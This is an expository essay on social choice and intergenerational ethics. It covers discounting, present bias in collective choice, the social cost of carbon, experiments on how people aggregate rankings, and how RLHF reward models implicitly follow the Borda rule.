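The criterion also still slightly favours earlier generations. It ranks 1, 0, 1, 0, … above 0, 1, 0, 1, …, although the only difference is that the better-off generation comes first in each pair. We could require the two streams to be equally good by allowing swaps within all the pairs at once, but Lauwers (2014) shows that this conflicts with strong Pareto and stationarity. Stationarity is the condition that if two streams start with the same level, removing the first generation from both does not change how they compare.

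The conflict appears in the streams 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …. Both are rearrangements of 1, 0, 1, 0, …, so all three streams are equally good. The first two both start with 0, so stationarity requires them to remain equally good when that 0 is removed, which leaves 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 1, 0, 1, 0, …. Then 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, … must also be exactly as good as 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …. But strong Pareto requires 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, … to be better, because it gives the first generation more and no generation less.

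### Giving later generations less weight

Discounting produces a complete ranking with scores, but it treats generations unequally. Pure time preference is the part of a discount rate that lowers the weight of wellbeing only because it comes later. It excludes reasons for giving less weight to future money, such as the expectation that people will be richer and need it less. At a yearly rate r, wellbeing t years from now has a weight of 1/(1 + r)^t. After 100 years, the weight is 0.90 at a rate of 0.1% and 0.23 at a rate of 1.5%.

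If the population is constant, these figures are also the share of the total weight given to everyone who lives after the next 100 years. At 1.5%, the next 100 years get 77% of the weight and all later years get 23%.

The economist Tjalling Koopmans derived discounting from five conditions, none of which openly favours the present. They are continuity, stationarity, some sensitivity to the first generation, and two further requirements: that a stream never becomes worse because some generations gain, and that trade-offs between some generations do not depend on how well off the others are. Together they imply a positive discount rate but do not determine its size. As Lauwers recounts, Koopmans admitted to an ethical preference for treating generations equally, but later said that denying distant generations a permanently higher level of consumption was "perhaps a pity, but not a sin".

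The best argument for discounting is that equal weight could demand too much of the people who come first. If an investment produces benefits forever, the total benefit eventually exceeds almost any sacrifice. Arrow concluded in 1999 that treating all generations alike conflicts with a strong intuition that no generation should have to save excessively. According to *Justifying social discounting* (Zuber and Asheim, 2011), the economist James Mirrlees had calculated that, without discounting, present generations should save up to half of their net income in plausible models. Rawls objected that this makes poorer generations sacrifice for richer ones, although he did not think a person's place in time matters in itself.

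Discounting solves this problem but gives the distant future little weight. Suppose wellbeing can range from 0 to 10, and one plan gives people 1 point more than another for the next 100 years, after which the two are equal for 100 years. At a discount rate of 1.5% a year, this advantage adds 0.77 points to the first plan's weighted average over all time. Everyone after year 200 has only 5% of the total weight, so even if the first plan left all of them at 0 and the second put them all at 10, the second would gain only 0.51 points and the first would still rank higher. The economist Graciela Chichilnisky calls this a dictatorship of the present.

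Lowering the discount rate does not always protect the future. In an example from Lauwers, a society can keep a forest for ever and have a wellbeing of 0.25 in every period. Or it can cut few trees for a number of periods, with a wellbeing of 0.1, then cut as many as it can for the same number of periods, with a wellbeing of 1, and have 0 ever after. With the best timing, the second plan scores 0.3025 and beats the sustainable one at any positive discount rate. If each period is a year, the forest is lost after about 108 years at a rate of 1.5%, and after about 1,600 years at 0.1%. John Ferejohn and Talbot Page argued in 1978 that it was therefore futile to search for a fair rate, and that we should use broader principles of fairness to rule out grossly unequal plans before discounting the rest.

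### Giving worse-off generations more weight

Zuber and Asheim propose discounting by rank instead of by date. The worst-off generation gets the most weight, the next worst-off gets a fixed fraction of that, and so on. If each generation is better off than the one before, this gives the same result as ordinary discounting. If climate change makes later generations poorer, they get more weight than earlier ones, as if the discount rate were negative.

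The table applies these rules to the three plans, assuming that a generation lasts 30 years. At a discount rate of 1.5% a year, each generation has 0.64 times the weight of the one before. The rank-discounted scores use the same factor.

| Plan | First generation | Every later generation | Discounted at 1.5% | Discounted at 0.1% | Rank-discounted | Worst-off generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
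| Save | 3 | 6 | 4.92 | 5.91 | 4.92 | 3 |
| Keep | 5 | 5 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5 |
| Spend | 8 | 4 | 5.44 | 4.12 | 4.00 | 4 |

Spend wins at a discount rate of 1.5%, and Save wins at 0.1%. Keep wins under rank-discounting, because the poor first generation under Save gets a large weight and the rich first generation under Spend gets none. The rich generation has infinitely many worse-off generations ranked ahead of it, so its wellbeing could rise from 8 to 1,000 without changing Spend's score.

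Rank-discounting even treats the stream 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … as no better than a stream of zeros, although every generation is better off in the first stream. So does maximin across generations, because the levels in the first stream get as close to 0 as we like. Maximin also ranks Save last. A poor first generation that followed maximin would never make itself poorer to benefit richer descendants, so economic growth might never begin.

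We can do somewhat better if wellbeing comes in steps. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, construct a rule for the levels 1, 2, 3 and so on. It ranks the stream with fewer generations at level 1 higher, breaks ties by comparing the number at level 2, and continues up the scale. The rule treats generations equally, gives each stream a score, and ranks a stream higher after any change that benefits all but a finite number of generations and harms none.

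Dubey and Laguzzi prove that such a rule exists only if the possible levels contain no series that goes on for ever both upwards and downwards. A scale of whole numbers with a lowest level meets this condition, but a scale containing every number from 0 to 1 does not, because it includes the series …, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, …. Their rule ranks two streams as equal whenever both have infinitely many generations at the lowest level, even if one generation in 100 is at that level in the first stream and 99 in 100 are in the second.

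### What if the future is finite?

All these theorems assume that there will always be another generation. A reader of the online essay *Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics* objected that life will very probably end. If we knew which generation would be the last, we could add up everyone's wellbeing, and the impossibility results would no longer apply.

But nobody knows when the end will come, and a guess can decide the result. Save has a larger total than Keep if there are at least four generations, the same total if there are three, and a smaller one if there are two. In reply to the objection, the essay distinguishes expecting life to end by a certain date from saying that it doesn't matter whether it does. If we stop counting at that date, we give no weight to anyone who lives after it.

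A better approach is to weight each generation by the probability that it will exist. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of dying out each year, it has about a 90% chance of surviving for 100 years. The weights are almost the same as with a pure time preference of 0.1% per year, but each generation counts fully if it exists. Expected total wellbeing is finite as long as each generation's wellbeing has the same upper limit.

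This works only if the risk stays high enough. If there is even a one-in-a-million chance that humanity will last forever, the expected total can be infinite again. Present choices also affect the risk, so we have to decide how good it is for another generation to exist at all. We cannot decide that by comparing fixed streams.

A finite total doesn't remove Arrow's worry about excessive saving either. With a 0.1% yearly risk and generations of 30 years, maximizing total expected wellbeing would still require the first generation to drop from 5 points to 0 if that raised every later generation from 5 to 5.16.

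## What happens when people value the future differently?

Discounting requires a rate, and people differ widely in how patient they are. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Pakhnin, 2021) describes a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries. Differences between countries made up only 13.5% of the variation in patience, and the rest was between people in the same country. Any country that decides how fast to spend its oil revenue or cut its emissions is therefore combining very different attitudes to the future.

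Suppose Ann and Bob share a fund and would equally enjoy anything it pays for. Each year of delay multiplies a benefit's weight by 0.9 for Ann and by 0.5 for Bob. These numbers are their discount factors.

| Years from now | Ann's weight | Bob's weight | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.001 | 0.175 |
| 11 | 0.314 | 0.0005 | 0.157 |

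Ann would always wait a year to get 13 points instead of 10, because 13 × 0.9 = 11.7. Bob never would, because 13 × 0.5 = 6.5. Neither ever has a reason to change their mind. But if they decide by averaging their weights, they choose 10 points today over 13 next year, because 13 × 0.70 = 9.1. They also prefer 13 points in year 11 to 10 points in year 10, by 2.04 to 1.75. When year 10 comes and they average their weights again, counting from that year, they will switch to taking the 10 points.

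The reversal happens because Bob gives almost no weight to anything ten years away, so Ann decides. Once the choice is near, Bob cares about it too. Averaging their preferences is alone enough to produce this present bias, which means preferring a smaller, earlier benefit only when it is near and is often attributed to weak self-control.

*Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) proves that any weighted sum has this bias if people get the same utility from the same benefits and at least two people with different discount factors have positive weight. If the discount factors in a large population are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weights on successive periods are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. This is hyperbolic discounting, which economists often use to describe impulsive individuals.

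### Why a single compromise rate fails

Ann and Bob could agree to use 0.7 as their joint discount factor every year. The weights would be 1, 0.7, 0.49 and so on, and their decisions would be consistent. But this rule can go against a preference they share. For example, suppose a plan gives them 47 points now, takes away 140 next year and gives them 100 the year after. Ann values it at 47 − 126 + 81 = 2, and Bob at 47 − 70 + 25 = 2, so both want it. With a discount factor of 0.7, it scores 47 − 98 + 49 = −2.

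Averaging their weights does respect their agreement, because the weight on the third payment is then 0.53 instead of 0.49. Consistency requires that weight to be the square of 0.7. The average of two different numbers' squares is always larger than the square of their average, so no compromise can meet both demands. (The conflict needs at least three dates. If only this year and next year mattered, 0.7 would work.)

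Jackson and Yariv prove that the problem extends beyond averages. If people's discount factors all differ, any smooth formula for the group's utility that respects unanimous preferences and is time consistent must copy one person's preferences. Zuber (2011), in *Can Social Preferences be both Stationary and Paretian?*, similarly proves that when people each have their own consumption, social preferences can satisfy both stationarity and the Pareto principle only if everyone discounts at the same constant rate.

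Voting has a different problem. In an example from Jackson and Yariv, with numbers added, three people with discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1 vote on three-year plans.

| Plan | Payments in years 0, 1 and 2 | Value at 0 | Value at 0.5 | Value at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| Late | 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| Early | 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

Late beats Even, Early beats Late, and Even beats Early, each by 2 votes to 1. Even, the favourite of the person in the middle, loses to Late, whereas the median voter's favourite would win if preferences were single-peaked. Jackson and Yariv prove that majority voting over all possible plans is intransitive unless a majority have the same discount factor. The intransitivity disappears if any two plans on offer differ only by moving benefits in one direction, earlier or later.

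### Sixty planners in a laboratory

In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) tested how people choose on behalf of others with different discount factors. Sixty participants at the University of California, Los Angeles, each made 38 choices between two sets of payoffs for a group of three. The computer then paid another participant as one of the three members.

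Coloured tokens stood for dates. In one pair of choices, a blue token was worth 1 cent to each of the first two members, while a red one, which stood for the next date, was worth 0.2 cents to the first and 0.9 to the second. The third member got 80 cents whatever the participant chose. The first choice was between 105 blue tokens, which would give the members 105, 105 and 80 cents, and 160 red ones, which would give them 32, 144 and 80. The second choice moved both options one date later, so the earlier option would give them 21, 95 and 80 cents and the later one 6, 130 and 80. The total was larger for the earlier option in the first choice (290 to 256) and for the later option in the second (216 to 196). More than a third of the participants switched from the earlier option in the first choice to the later option in the second.

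Over all such pairs of choices, three quarters of the participants were present-biased and only one participant was consistent. Jackson and Yariv also estimated how much each participant cared about the total payoff and about equality. Just under a third acted as if only the total mattered, and the others also gave some weight to equality.

The experiment involved no actual waiting. Participants in the main sessions saw only the payoffs, but choices were much the same in extra sessions that showed the tokens and discount factors. The results are good evidence that people who care about totals will produce a present-biased pattern without intending to, but weaker evidence that they would accept the inconsistency if someone pointed it out.

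### Letting the weights shift

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, reply that Jackson and Yariv's definition of consistency demands too much. They distinguish three properties:

- Time consistency: a plan that is best today is still best when tomorrow comes.
- Time invariance: the group ranks future plans in the same way whatever the date.
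- Stationarity, as in the last section: starting both plans a year later does not change today's ranking of them.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. A group that averages different discount factors cannot satisfy stationarity, so it must give up at least one of the other two. Jackson and Yariv assumed time invariance, so the group had to be time-inconsistent. If the group's preferences may depend on the date, it can be consistent.

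To do this, the group multiplies each person's weight by that person's discount factor every year. If Ann and Bob start with equal weights, Ann has 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 64%, of the total weight after one year and 99.7% after ten. In year 10, they will therefore wait for the 13 points, as planned.

Whether this is fair to Bob depends on how we measure his welfare. If we count his whole life as he valued it at the start, his weight never changes, because he cared little about year 10 then. But when year 10 comes, he cares about it as much as Ann does and has almost no say. Millner and Heal favour consistency for a fixed group of people, and think time invariance may describe decisions better when one group succeeds another, as generations do.

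The shift is harsher when people consume separately. Suppose Ann and Bob divide what they produce each year, and each person's utility is the logarithm of what they get. The Pareto optimal plan that starts with equal shares gives Bob 36% after one year and 0.3% after ten. As Pakhnin explains, even a tiny difference in patience eventually leaves the less patient person with almost nothing. Bob agreed to this plan when he was younger, much as he agreed to the bet on the cake in Critch and Russell's example, but the Pareto principle doesn't protect him when he is older if it is applied only at the start.

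### Counting later generations' preferences

Another reply also counts the preferences of people who do not exist yet. Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, assume that each generation lives for one period and cares about later generations, but less about more distant ones. They require a planner to follow a preference only if every member of every present and future generation shares it. This requirement is weaker than following every preference shared by everyone alive today, and it allows the planner to use one constant discount factor while giving everybody positive weight.

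The extra generations help because the second generation gives full weight to its own period. Suppose Ann and Bob have different tastes, each has a descendant like themselves in every generation, and a planner gives each family's tastes half the weight. If the planner's discount factor is 0.95, each family's tastes should get a weight of 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 in the second period. Ann's concern for that period supplies 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so her child's preferences get the remaining 0.025. Bob's concern supplies 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which leaves 0.225 for his child's preferences.

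If the planner's discount factor is 0.8, Ann's tastes should get a weight of only 0.40 in the second period. Ann already supplies 0.45, so her child would need a negative weight. The planner must therefore be more patient than Ann, who is more patient than Bob. If everyone had the same tastes, only the combined weight would matter, and over a finite number of periods the planner would only have to be more patient than Bob. Feng and Ke show that the higher threshold applies whenever people's tastes differ enough, in a precise mathematical sense, and also when the number of periods is infinite. For people who do not discount at a constant rate, the thresholds depend on how they discount the distant future. A planner below the threshold is then sure to violate the condition only if there are enough periods.

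Feng and Ke conclude that a discount rate near zero is justifiable. Their theorem supports patience, but one unusually patient person can set the minimum level of patience for everyone, however many others disagree. Even a slight difference in tastes can raise that minimum from the least patient person's discount factor to the most patient person's. The planner may also overrule everyone alive. If all living people wanted to use up a forest, the planner could refuse on behalf of descendants whose preferences the model assumes.

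### Averages and worst cases

Chambers and Echenique (2018), in *On Multiple Discount Rates*, ask which rules follow from different conditions on fairness and on comparisons between generations. One set of conditions leads to a utilitarian rule, which averages over the discount rates. Another leads to a worst-case rule, which scores each plan using the discount rate that gives it the lowest value. A third, mixed rule uses several ways of weighting the rates and scores each plan by the least favourable one.

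We can apply these rules to the three plans from the last section, this time using Ann's and Bob's discount factors from one generation to the next. Each score is a weighted average of wellbeing over all generations.

| Plan | First generation, then all later ones | Ann (0.9) | Bob (0.5) | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save | 3, then 6 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Keep | 5, then 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
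| Spend | 8, then 4 | 4.4 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.4 |

Spend has the highest average, and Keep does best in the worst case. Under the mixed rule, Spend wins if Ann's share of the weight can range from 40% to 60%, while Keep wins if it can range from a third to two thirds.

Even with a plain average, the result depends on how we define equal treatment. In the table, each person's weights over all generations add up to the same total. If we instead give each person a weight of 1 on the first generation, as in the example of the fund, Ann's weights add up to 10 and Bob's to 2. Save then wins, with an average of 5.5. Each plan can therefore win under a rule that treats Ann and Bob alike.

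An earlier draft by Chambers and Echenique explains what favours the worst-case rule. One condition is, roughly, that smoother streams of wellbeing are better. This requires a weaker form of stationarity, because adding the same first generation to two streams may make one smoother and so reverse their ranking. Someone who sees no value in smoothness has little reason to accept the rule.

### Asking the experts

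Governments often take advice from economists on how to value the future instead of surveying the public. In 2001 Martin Weitzman published a survey of more than 2,000 economists, whose discount rates for evaluating climate policy ranged from −3% to 27%, with a mean of about 4%. Fifty especially distinguished economists disagreed just as much.

In *Discounting disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman and colleagues surveyed over 200 researchers who had published on discounting. The researchers' recommended discount rates ranged from 0% to 10%, with a median of 2% and a mean of 2.3%. They agreed more about which rates were acceptable. More than three quarters found 2% acceptable, and 92% would accept some rate between 1% and 3%.

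These are rates for discounting money, and they include more than pure time preference. In the simplest formula, the Ramsey rule, the rate is pure time preference plus the product of the expected growth rate and a number for how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change for the British government used 0.1% + 1 × 1.3% = 1.4%. In Drupp and colleagues' survey, the most common answer for pure time preference was zero, though the median was 0.5% and the mean 1.1%. Many experts recommended a rate quite different from the one the formula gave for their answers, often because they wanted to allow for uncertainty or for other ideas of fairness.

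If every expert likes a rate less the further it is from their own, the median of 2% would beat any other rate in a majority vote. But using the median rate would not always select the plan the majority prefers. In the vote on Even, Late and Early, the median discount factor of 0.5 would have selected Even, although two of the three voters preferred Late.

Weitzman proposed averaging the experts' discount factors instead of their rates. Suppose one expert recommends 1% and another 7%. At their average rate of 4%, damage of $1 million in 100 years counts as about $20,000 today. At 1% it counts as $370,000 and at 7% as about $1,000. The average of these two values is $185,000, more than nine times the value at 4% and equivalent to using a single rate of 1.7%. Over 300 years the equivalent rate is 1.2%, and it keeps falling towards 1% as the period lengthens, because the expert with the higher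 rate gives almost no weight to the distant future.

This is the same averaging that made Ann and Bob inconsistent. It is easier to defend if the experts disagree about a fact, such as future economic growth, because a government that changes its plans after learning the answer is not being inconsistent. If they disagree about how much future people should count, later discoveries may not settle it. *Decreasing Impatience* (2021) describes a model in which each person thinks there is a small chance they will later be persuaded that a different discount rate is right. As a result, their rates for the distant future all move towards the lowest one.

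### The social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is an estimate, in money, of the damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. The gas stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so the estimate depends heavily on the discount rate. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives the example of a $10 trillion investment that would prevent $100 trillion of damage in 100 years. Preventing that damage is worth about $14 trillion today at a rate of 2%, which makes the investment worthwhile, but only $5 trillion at 3%.

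Official American estimates of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide have changed with each administration. The Obama administration's estimate was $42 for emissions in 2020. The first Trump administration lowered it to $7 or less, largely by counting only damage within the United States, which is a judgment about whose losses matter and not about time. In 2021 the Biden administration returned to the earlier method and estimated $51 at a discount rate of 3%. Two years later it adopted a new model and a rate of 2%, and the estimate rose to $190. The Cato Institute attributes most of that rise to the lower rate, since at 3% the new model gives a figure much closer to the old estimate.

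The Biden administration justified a 2% discount rate by pointing to falling returns on government bonds. Those returns reflect how people alive today save for their own purposes, and people with more money to invest have more influence on them. Using bond returns to set the discount rate therefore also weights people's preferences, and it leaves out later generations.

In January 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop considering the social cost of carbon. In February 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency repealed its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, which was the legal basis for its limits on vehicle emissions. Officials said that ending those limits would save Americans more than $1.3 trillion. McDonald (2026) points out in *EPA’s Misleading Claim of $1.3 Trillion in Deregulatory ‘Savings’* that this figure includes none of the limits' benefits, and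 that one of the agency's own calculations suggested the repeal could cost billions. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* puts the net cost at more than $700 billion over about 25 years. Leaving climate damage out of such a calculation has the same effect on the total as setting the social cost of carbon at zero. If emissions cause any net harm, no positive discount rate in the experts' range would reduce the social cost of carbon to zero.

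## How do people think conflicting preferences should be combined?

Most of the judgments about rules so far have come from theorists and officials. Some economists have run experiments in which other people combine preferences. Participants usually decide for a group they do not belong to, so that self-interest doesn't affect their answers.

The most thorough of these studies is *Interpreting the Will of the People* (Ambuehl and Bernheim, 2021). In its main part, 405 students in Zurich decided how to divide five tasks, such as transcribing speech and filtering hate speech, among five online workers. The students saw how each worker ranked three ways of assigning the tasks, but not what the assignments were, so they could not favour tasks they liked. For one student in four, one of the decisions applied to a real group, but the student did not know which one.

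Five people can rank three options in 42 different ways, ignoring who holds which ranking and what the options are called. The experiment used the 17 that best distinguish one rule from another. One of them is our five-person example without D, in which three people rank the options A, B, C and two rank them C, B, A. Majority voting and the Borda rule both pick A, but 61% of the students chose B.

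Scoring rules can explain this choice. They give an option 1 point for each first place, 0 for each last place and from 0 to 1 point for each second place. A second place is worth half a point under the Borda rule and 0 under plurality voting, in which the option with the most first places wins. In our example, B wins if a second place is worth more than 0.6 points.

| How the five people rank the options | B wins if a second place is worth more than | Students choosing A | Students choosing B |
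|---|---|---|---|
| Three A, B, C; one C, B, A; one B, C, A | 0.5 | 24% | 75% |
| Three A, B, C; two C, B, A | 0.6 | 38% | 61% |
| Four A, B, C; one C, B, A | 0.8 | 70% | 29% |

A majority ranked A first in every row, yet more than a quarter of the students rejected A even when four out of five people ranked it first.

Ambuehl and Bernheim compared each student's 17 choices with 22 rules. For 62.5% of students, the best match was a scoring rule that gives more than half a point for second place. These students cared more about sparing people their last choice than about giving them their first. Fewer than 5% matched majority voting, about 1% matched plurality voting, and almost nobody insisted on unanimity. The majority share rises to 10.6% if we count every rule that picks the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. The matches were close, and 42% of students followed their rule perfectly.

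The same students also chose which of Switzerland's five largest parties would receive a 30-franc donation on behalf of five citizens, again without knowing which party was which. The share using rules that favour compromise more than Borda does was 13.6 percentage points lower than in the work tasks. But the rule a student used in the work tasks predicted about three quarters of that student's political choices, compared with a third for random guessing.

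To compare countries, Ambuehl and Bernheim had 805 Americans and 712 Swedes choose which of four charities should receive a donation. The two countries' traditions of government differ greatly, but the mix of rules people used was almost the same. In two of the questions, the Condorcet winner scored lower than another option under every scoring rule that gives more points for a higher place. Only 8.0% of the Americans and 5.8% of the Swedes chose the Condorcet winner both times.

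### Reading intensity into ranks

People who favour compromise may be using rankings to guess how strongly others feel. In one test, students saw how five workers ranked three options. Three ranked them XYZ, one YXZ and one YZX. Most workers preferred X to Y, but 63% of the students chose Y. When Z was no longer available but still appeared in the rankings, 57% chose Y. When Z was removed from the rankings too, 99% chose X.

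Arrow's independence condition forbids using people's views of Z in this way. The students may have reasoned, as Maskin does, that the worker who put Z between Y and X strongly prefers Y to X. But they would have made the same choices if they had only wanted to avoid any option that someone ranked last.

Ambuehl and Bernheim therefore also asked the students how much pay workers would demand for their first, second and third choices, and how much citizens would pay to support or prevent each donation. Students who thought a second choice was worth more also gave it more points, but the link was weak. Students who put its value 0.1 higher, on a scale from last choice to first, gave it only about 0.017 more points on average. For the work tasks alone, the link was not statistically significant. Students who favoured compromise in one setting also tended to favour it in the other, although their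 estimates of people's feelings in the two settings were unrelated. The revised paper, *Social preferences over ordinal outcomes* (2024), concludes that ranks matter both in themselves and as clues to how strongly people feel.

### Legislators and the public

In *Politicians' Social Welfare Criteria*, Ambuehl, Blesse and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with German legislators. They invited all 2,588 members of the federal and state parliaments, and 423 responded. Each legislator chose, on behalf of five citizens, which of three unnamed political foundations should receive 30 euros. When three citizens ranked the options A, B, C and two ranked them B, C, A, about three quarters of the legislators chose B. When four ranked them A, B, C and one ranked them C, B, A, a quarter still chose B, much like the Zurich students.

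A scoring rule best matched 73% of the legislators, and 82% of those, or about 60% of all the legislators, gave more than half a point for second place. Members of centrist parties favoured compromise more than members of the parties furthest to the left and right did.

The legislators also estimated how much citizens would pay to bring about or prevent each donation. The average estimates were €17.85 for a first choice, €6.36 for a second and −€0.71 for a last, which puts a second choice only 38% of the way from last to first. If the legislators had always picked the option with the highest total estimate, they would have chosen the majority's option 64% of the time, but they chose it only 41% of the time. One explanation is that they gave extra weight to whoever would do worst. However, willingness to pay is a poor measure of well-being, and Ambuehl and colleagues' estimate of that extra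 weight was too imprecise to rule out zero.

More than 1,300 members of the German public faced the same choices. They picked the compromise option 53% of the time, compared with 55% for the legislators, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups chose the compromise more often than the majority's option, but members of the public predicted the opposite for legislators and for other citizens.

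### Adding or multiplying

*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) gave people numbers instead of the rankings used in these experiments, to test whether they would favour the proposal with the largest sum of benefits or the largest product. American participants chose the "best compromise" among three health proposals, given how much each would help three equally large groups. In one case, the first proposal would cut the cost of a medical visit by 1 dollar for one group and 101 dollars for each of the others, while the second would cut it by 51 dollars for everyone. The first has the larger sum, 203 to 153, but the second has the larger product, 132,651 to 10,201. Other cases involved waiting times, travel times and years of life.

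Moore and colleagues tested 18 sets of numbers in which different proposals had the largest sum and the largest product, and collected 216 answers for each version of the survey. In the three versions with charts, between 145 and 165 answers matched the product and between 24 and 38 matched the sum. In the version with only numbers, 116 matched the product and 37 matched the sum. The results with charts are more reliable, because many people struggled without them. When the same proposal had both the largest sum and the largest product, only 56 of 132 answers were for that proposal in the version without charts, compared with at least 85 in each version with charts.

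Participants also favoured the product over maximin. But these results do not show that people multiply utilities, because the numbers were dollars, days and years rather than utilities. Someone who thinks a group's first 50 dollars do more good than its next 50 could choose 51 dollars for everyone because they think it produces more total well-being. A sum with a moderate penalty for inequality also matched the product in every scenario tested. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people dislike leaving one group with almost nothing than that they use a particular formula. Asking for the best "compromise" may also have encouraged participants to choose the more equal proposal.

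Moore and colleagues gave the same problems to several language models. When the two rules disagreed, the June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 gave answers that matched the product even more often than people's did. The model differed from people mainly when the rules agreed. In scenarios that used only the amounts 1, 51 and 101, it usually picked the proposal favoured by both rules no more often than chance, but it did better than chance when the amounts could be any whole number from 1 to 101. GPT-4 could usually find the largest sum or product when asked, so poor arithmetic does not explain the difference. Models have improved greatly since then, so these results are weak evidence of what current ones would choose.

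### Using opinions to choose a rule

Experiments like these can correct factual claims, such as that most people equate the will of the people with the will of the majority. They can't show which rule is right, because most people could be mistaken. Moore and colleagues point out that philosophers often defend a rule with their own intuitions about one or two cases. If intuitions count as evidence, those of many people about many cases should count for more. But as with Condorcet's jurors, agreement can mislead if people are usually wrong, and we have no separate way to check whether they are usually right about fairness.

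Even if we decided to follow people's opinions, we would need a rule for combining them. Choosing compromise because more than 60% of the students favoured it would be majority voting, which few of those students used.

Suppose 62 out of 100 people rank three rules in the order compromise, Borda, majority, and the other 38 rank them in the reverse order. The compromise rule is a scoring rule that gives 0.7 points for second place.

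| Rule used to choose a rule | Result | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Compromise beats each of the others 62–38 | Compromise |
| Borda | Compromise 62, Borda 50, majority 38 | Compromise |
| Compromise | Borda 70, compromise 62, majority 38 | Borda |

In the first section, majority voting and the sum each selected themselves when used to choose a rule, but here no rule does. We could ask the 100 people which of the three methods to use for choosing a rule, but we would then need another rule to combine their answers, and further surveys would only repeat the problem. This doesn't matter when nearly everyone agrees, because every reasonable rule then gives the same result. The students nearly agreed that plurality voting is a bad way to choose for a group, but they disagreed about how much a second place is worth.

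One reply is that a rule can be legitimate without being proved right. Ambuehl and Bernheim mention the argument that policymakers in a democracy should defer to citizens' judgments about how to combine preferences. Similar results in Switzerland, the United States, Sweden and Germany strengthen this argument, since a government that favoured compromise would not be imposing the view of a small elite. But all four are rich Western democracies, and the participants had nothing to lose. Three people who had to give up their first choice for the sake of the other two might feel differently. Widespread agreement gives officials a reason to choose a rule when they have to use one, but the people who lose out can still ask for a better justification.

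### Good outcomes and good voting procedures

Someone can think that B is the best outcome for the five people and still not want an election rule that is designed to pick it. The participants in these experiments knew the group's true preferences, whereas an election relies on what voters report. In our example without D, a rule that gives 0.7 points for second place picks B, but one of A's supporters could make A win by ranking B last, just as under the Borda rule with all four options. Ambuehl and Bernheim conclude in the 2024 revision of their paper that principles that make manipulation difficult tend to produce outcomes people find unappealing.

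Experts on voting also choose differently when asked about procedures. Ambuehl and Bernheim mention an informal vote in which 22 experts considered 18 voting rules. Approval voting came first and instant runoff, which was used in the Oakland school board race, came second. But fewer than 5% of the Zurich students made choices that matched any kind of runoff. The experts used approval voting for their own vote, so their result also depended on which rule was chosen beforehand.

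Other experiments, like Weber's, ask people to choose a procedure before they know how they will be affected. In *Minority Protection in Voting Mechanisms*, by Grüner, Engelmann and colleagues, people chose how many votes a policy should need to pass. On average, they adjusted this number to suit how possible gains and losses were distributed, for example when a few people could lose a lot. People act more in their own interest once they know more about their own position, and Hoffmann and Renes find that people's preferences between procedures depend on how much they expect to gain.

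People may also endorse a procedure without realising what it will do, so showing them the results can help. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023) compares two ways for residents to decide how to spend a public budget. One funds the most popular projects first until the money runs out. The other gives each voter an equal share of the budget, which can go only to projects that the voter supports. After seeing the results of both, 79% of participants rated the equal-shares method higher. People's answers can still depend on whether they are asked which results are desirable or which are fair. *What Should We Optimize in Participatory Budgeting?* (2021), another experiment on public budgets, found signs that these are not always the same.

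## Which aggregation rules do AI training methods apply?

Developers of AI language models also combine many people's preferences, usually without choosing a voting rule. Their training methods still apply one, which in the simplest case is the Borda rule.

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers. They then adjust the language model to give higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for answering too differently from before.

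Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability. If two answers X and Y have scores r(X) and r(Y), the formula says that a person will choose X with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r(X) − r(Y)))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored option a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training fits the scores that make people's actual choices most likely. This makes sense if everyone has the same standards and sometimes makes mistakes. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that the method treats conflicting choices as noise around a shared truth. If people want different things, fitting a single set of scores determines whose preferences are overridden.

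### Why the scores follow the Borda rule

Suppose developers have unlimited comparisons of a fixed list of answers to one question, with every pair equally common, and can give each answer any score. Let P(X, Y) be the share of choices that favour X over Y, and F(X, Y) the share that the formula predicts. If we raise X's score slightly, the logarithm of the likelihood changes in proportion to the sum of P(X, Y) − F(X, Y) over all other answers Y. At the best fit this sum must be zero, because otherwise changing X's score would improve the fit. Each answer's predicted win rate therefore equals its actual win rate.

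If we count an answer's comparison with itself as half a win, every answer is compared with the same set of answers, and its predicted win rate rises with its score by the same function. So one answer has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher actual win rate. If people always choose the answer they prefer, each person gives an answer one win for every answer they rank below it, which is how the Borda rule awards points. Halpern and colleagues trace the key equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results.

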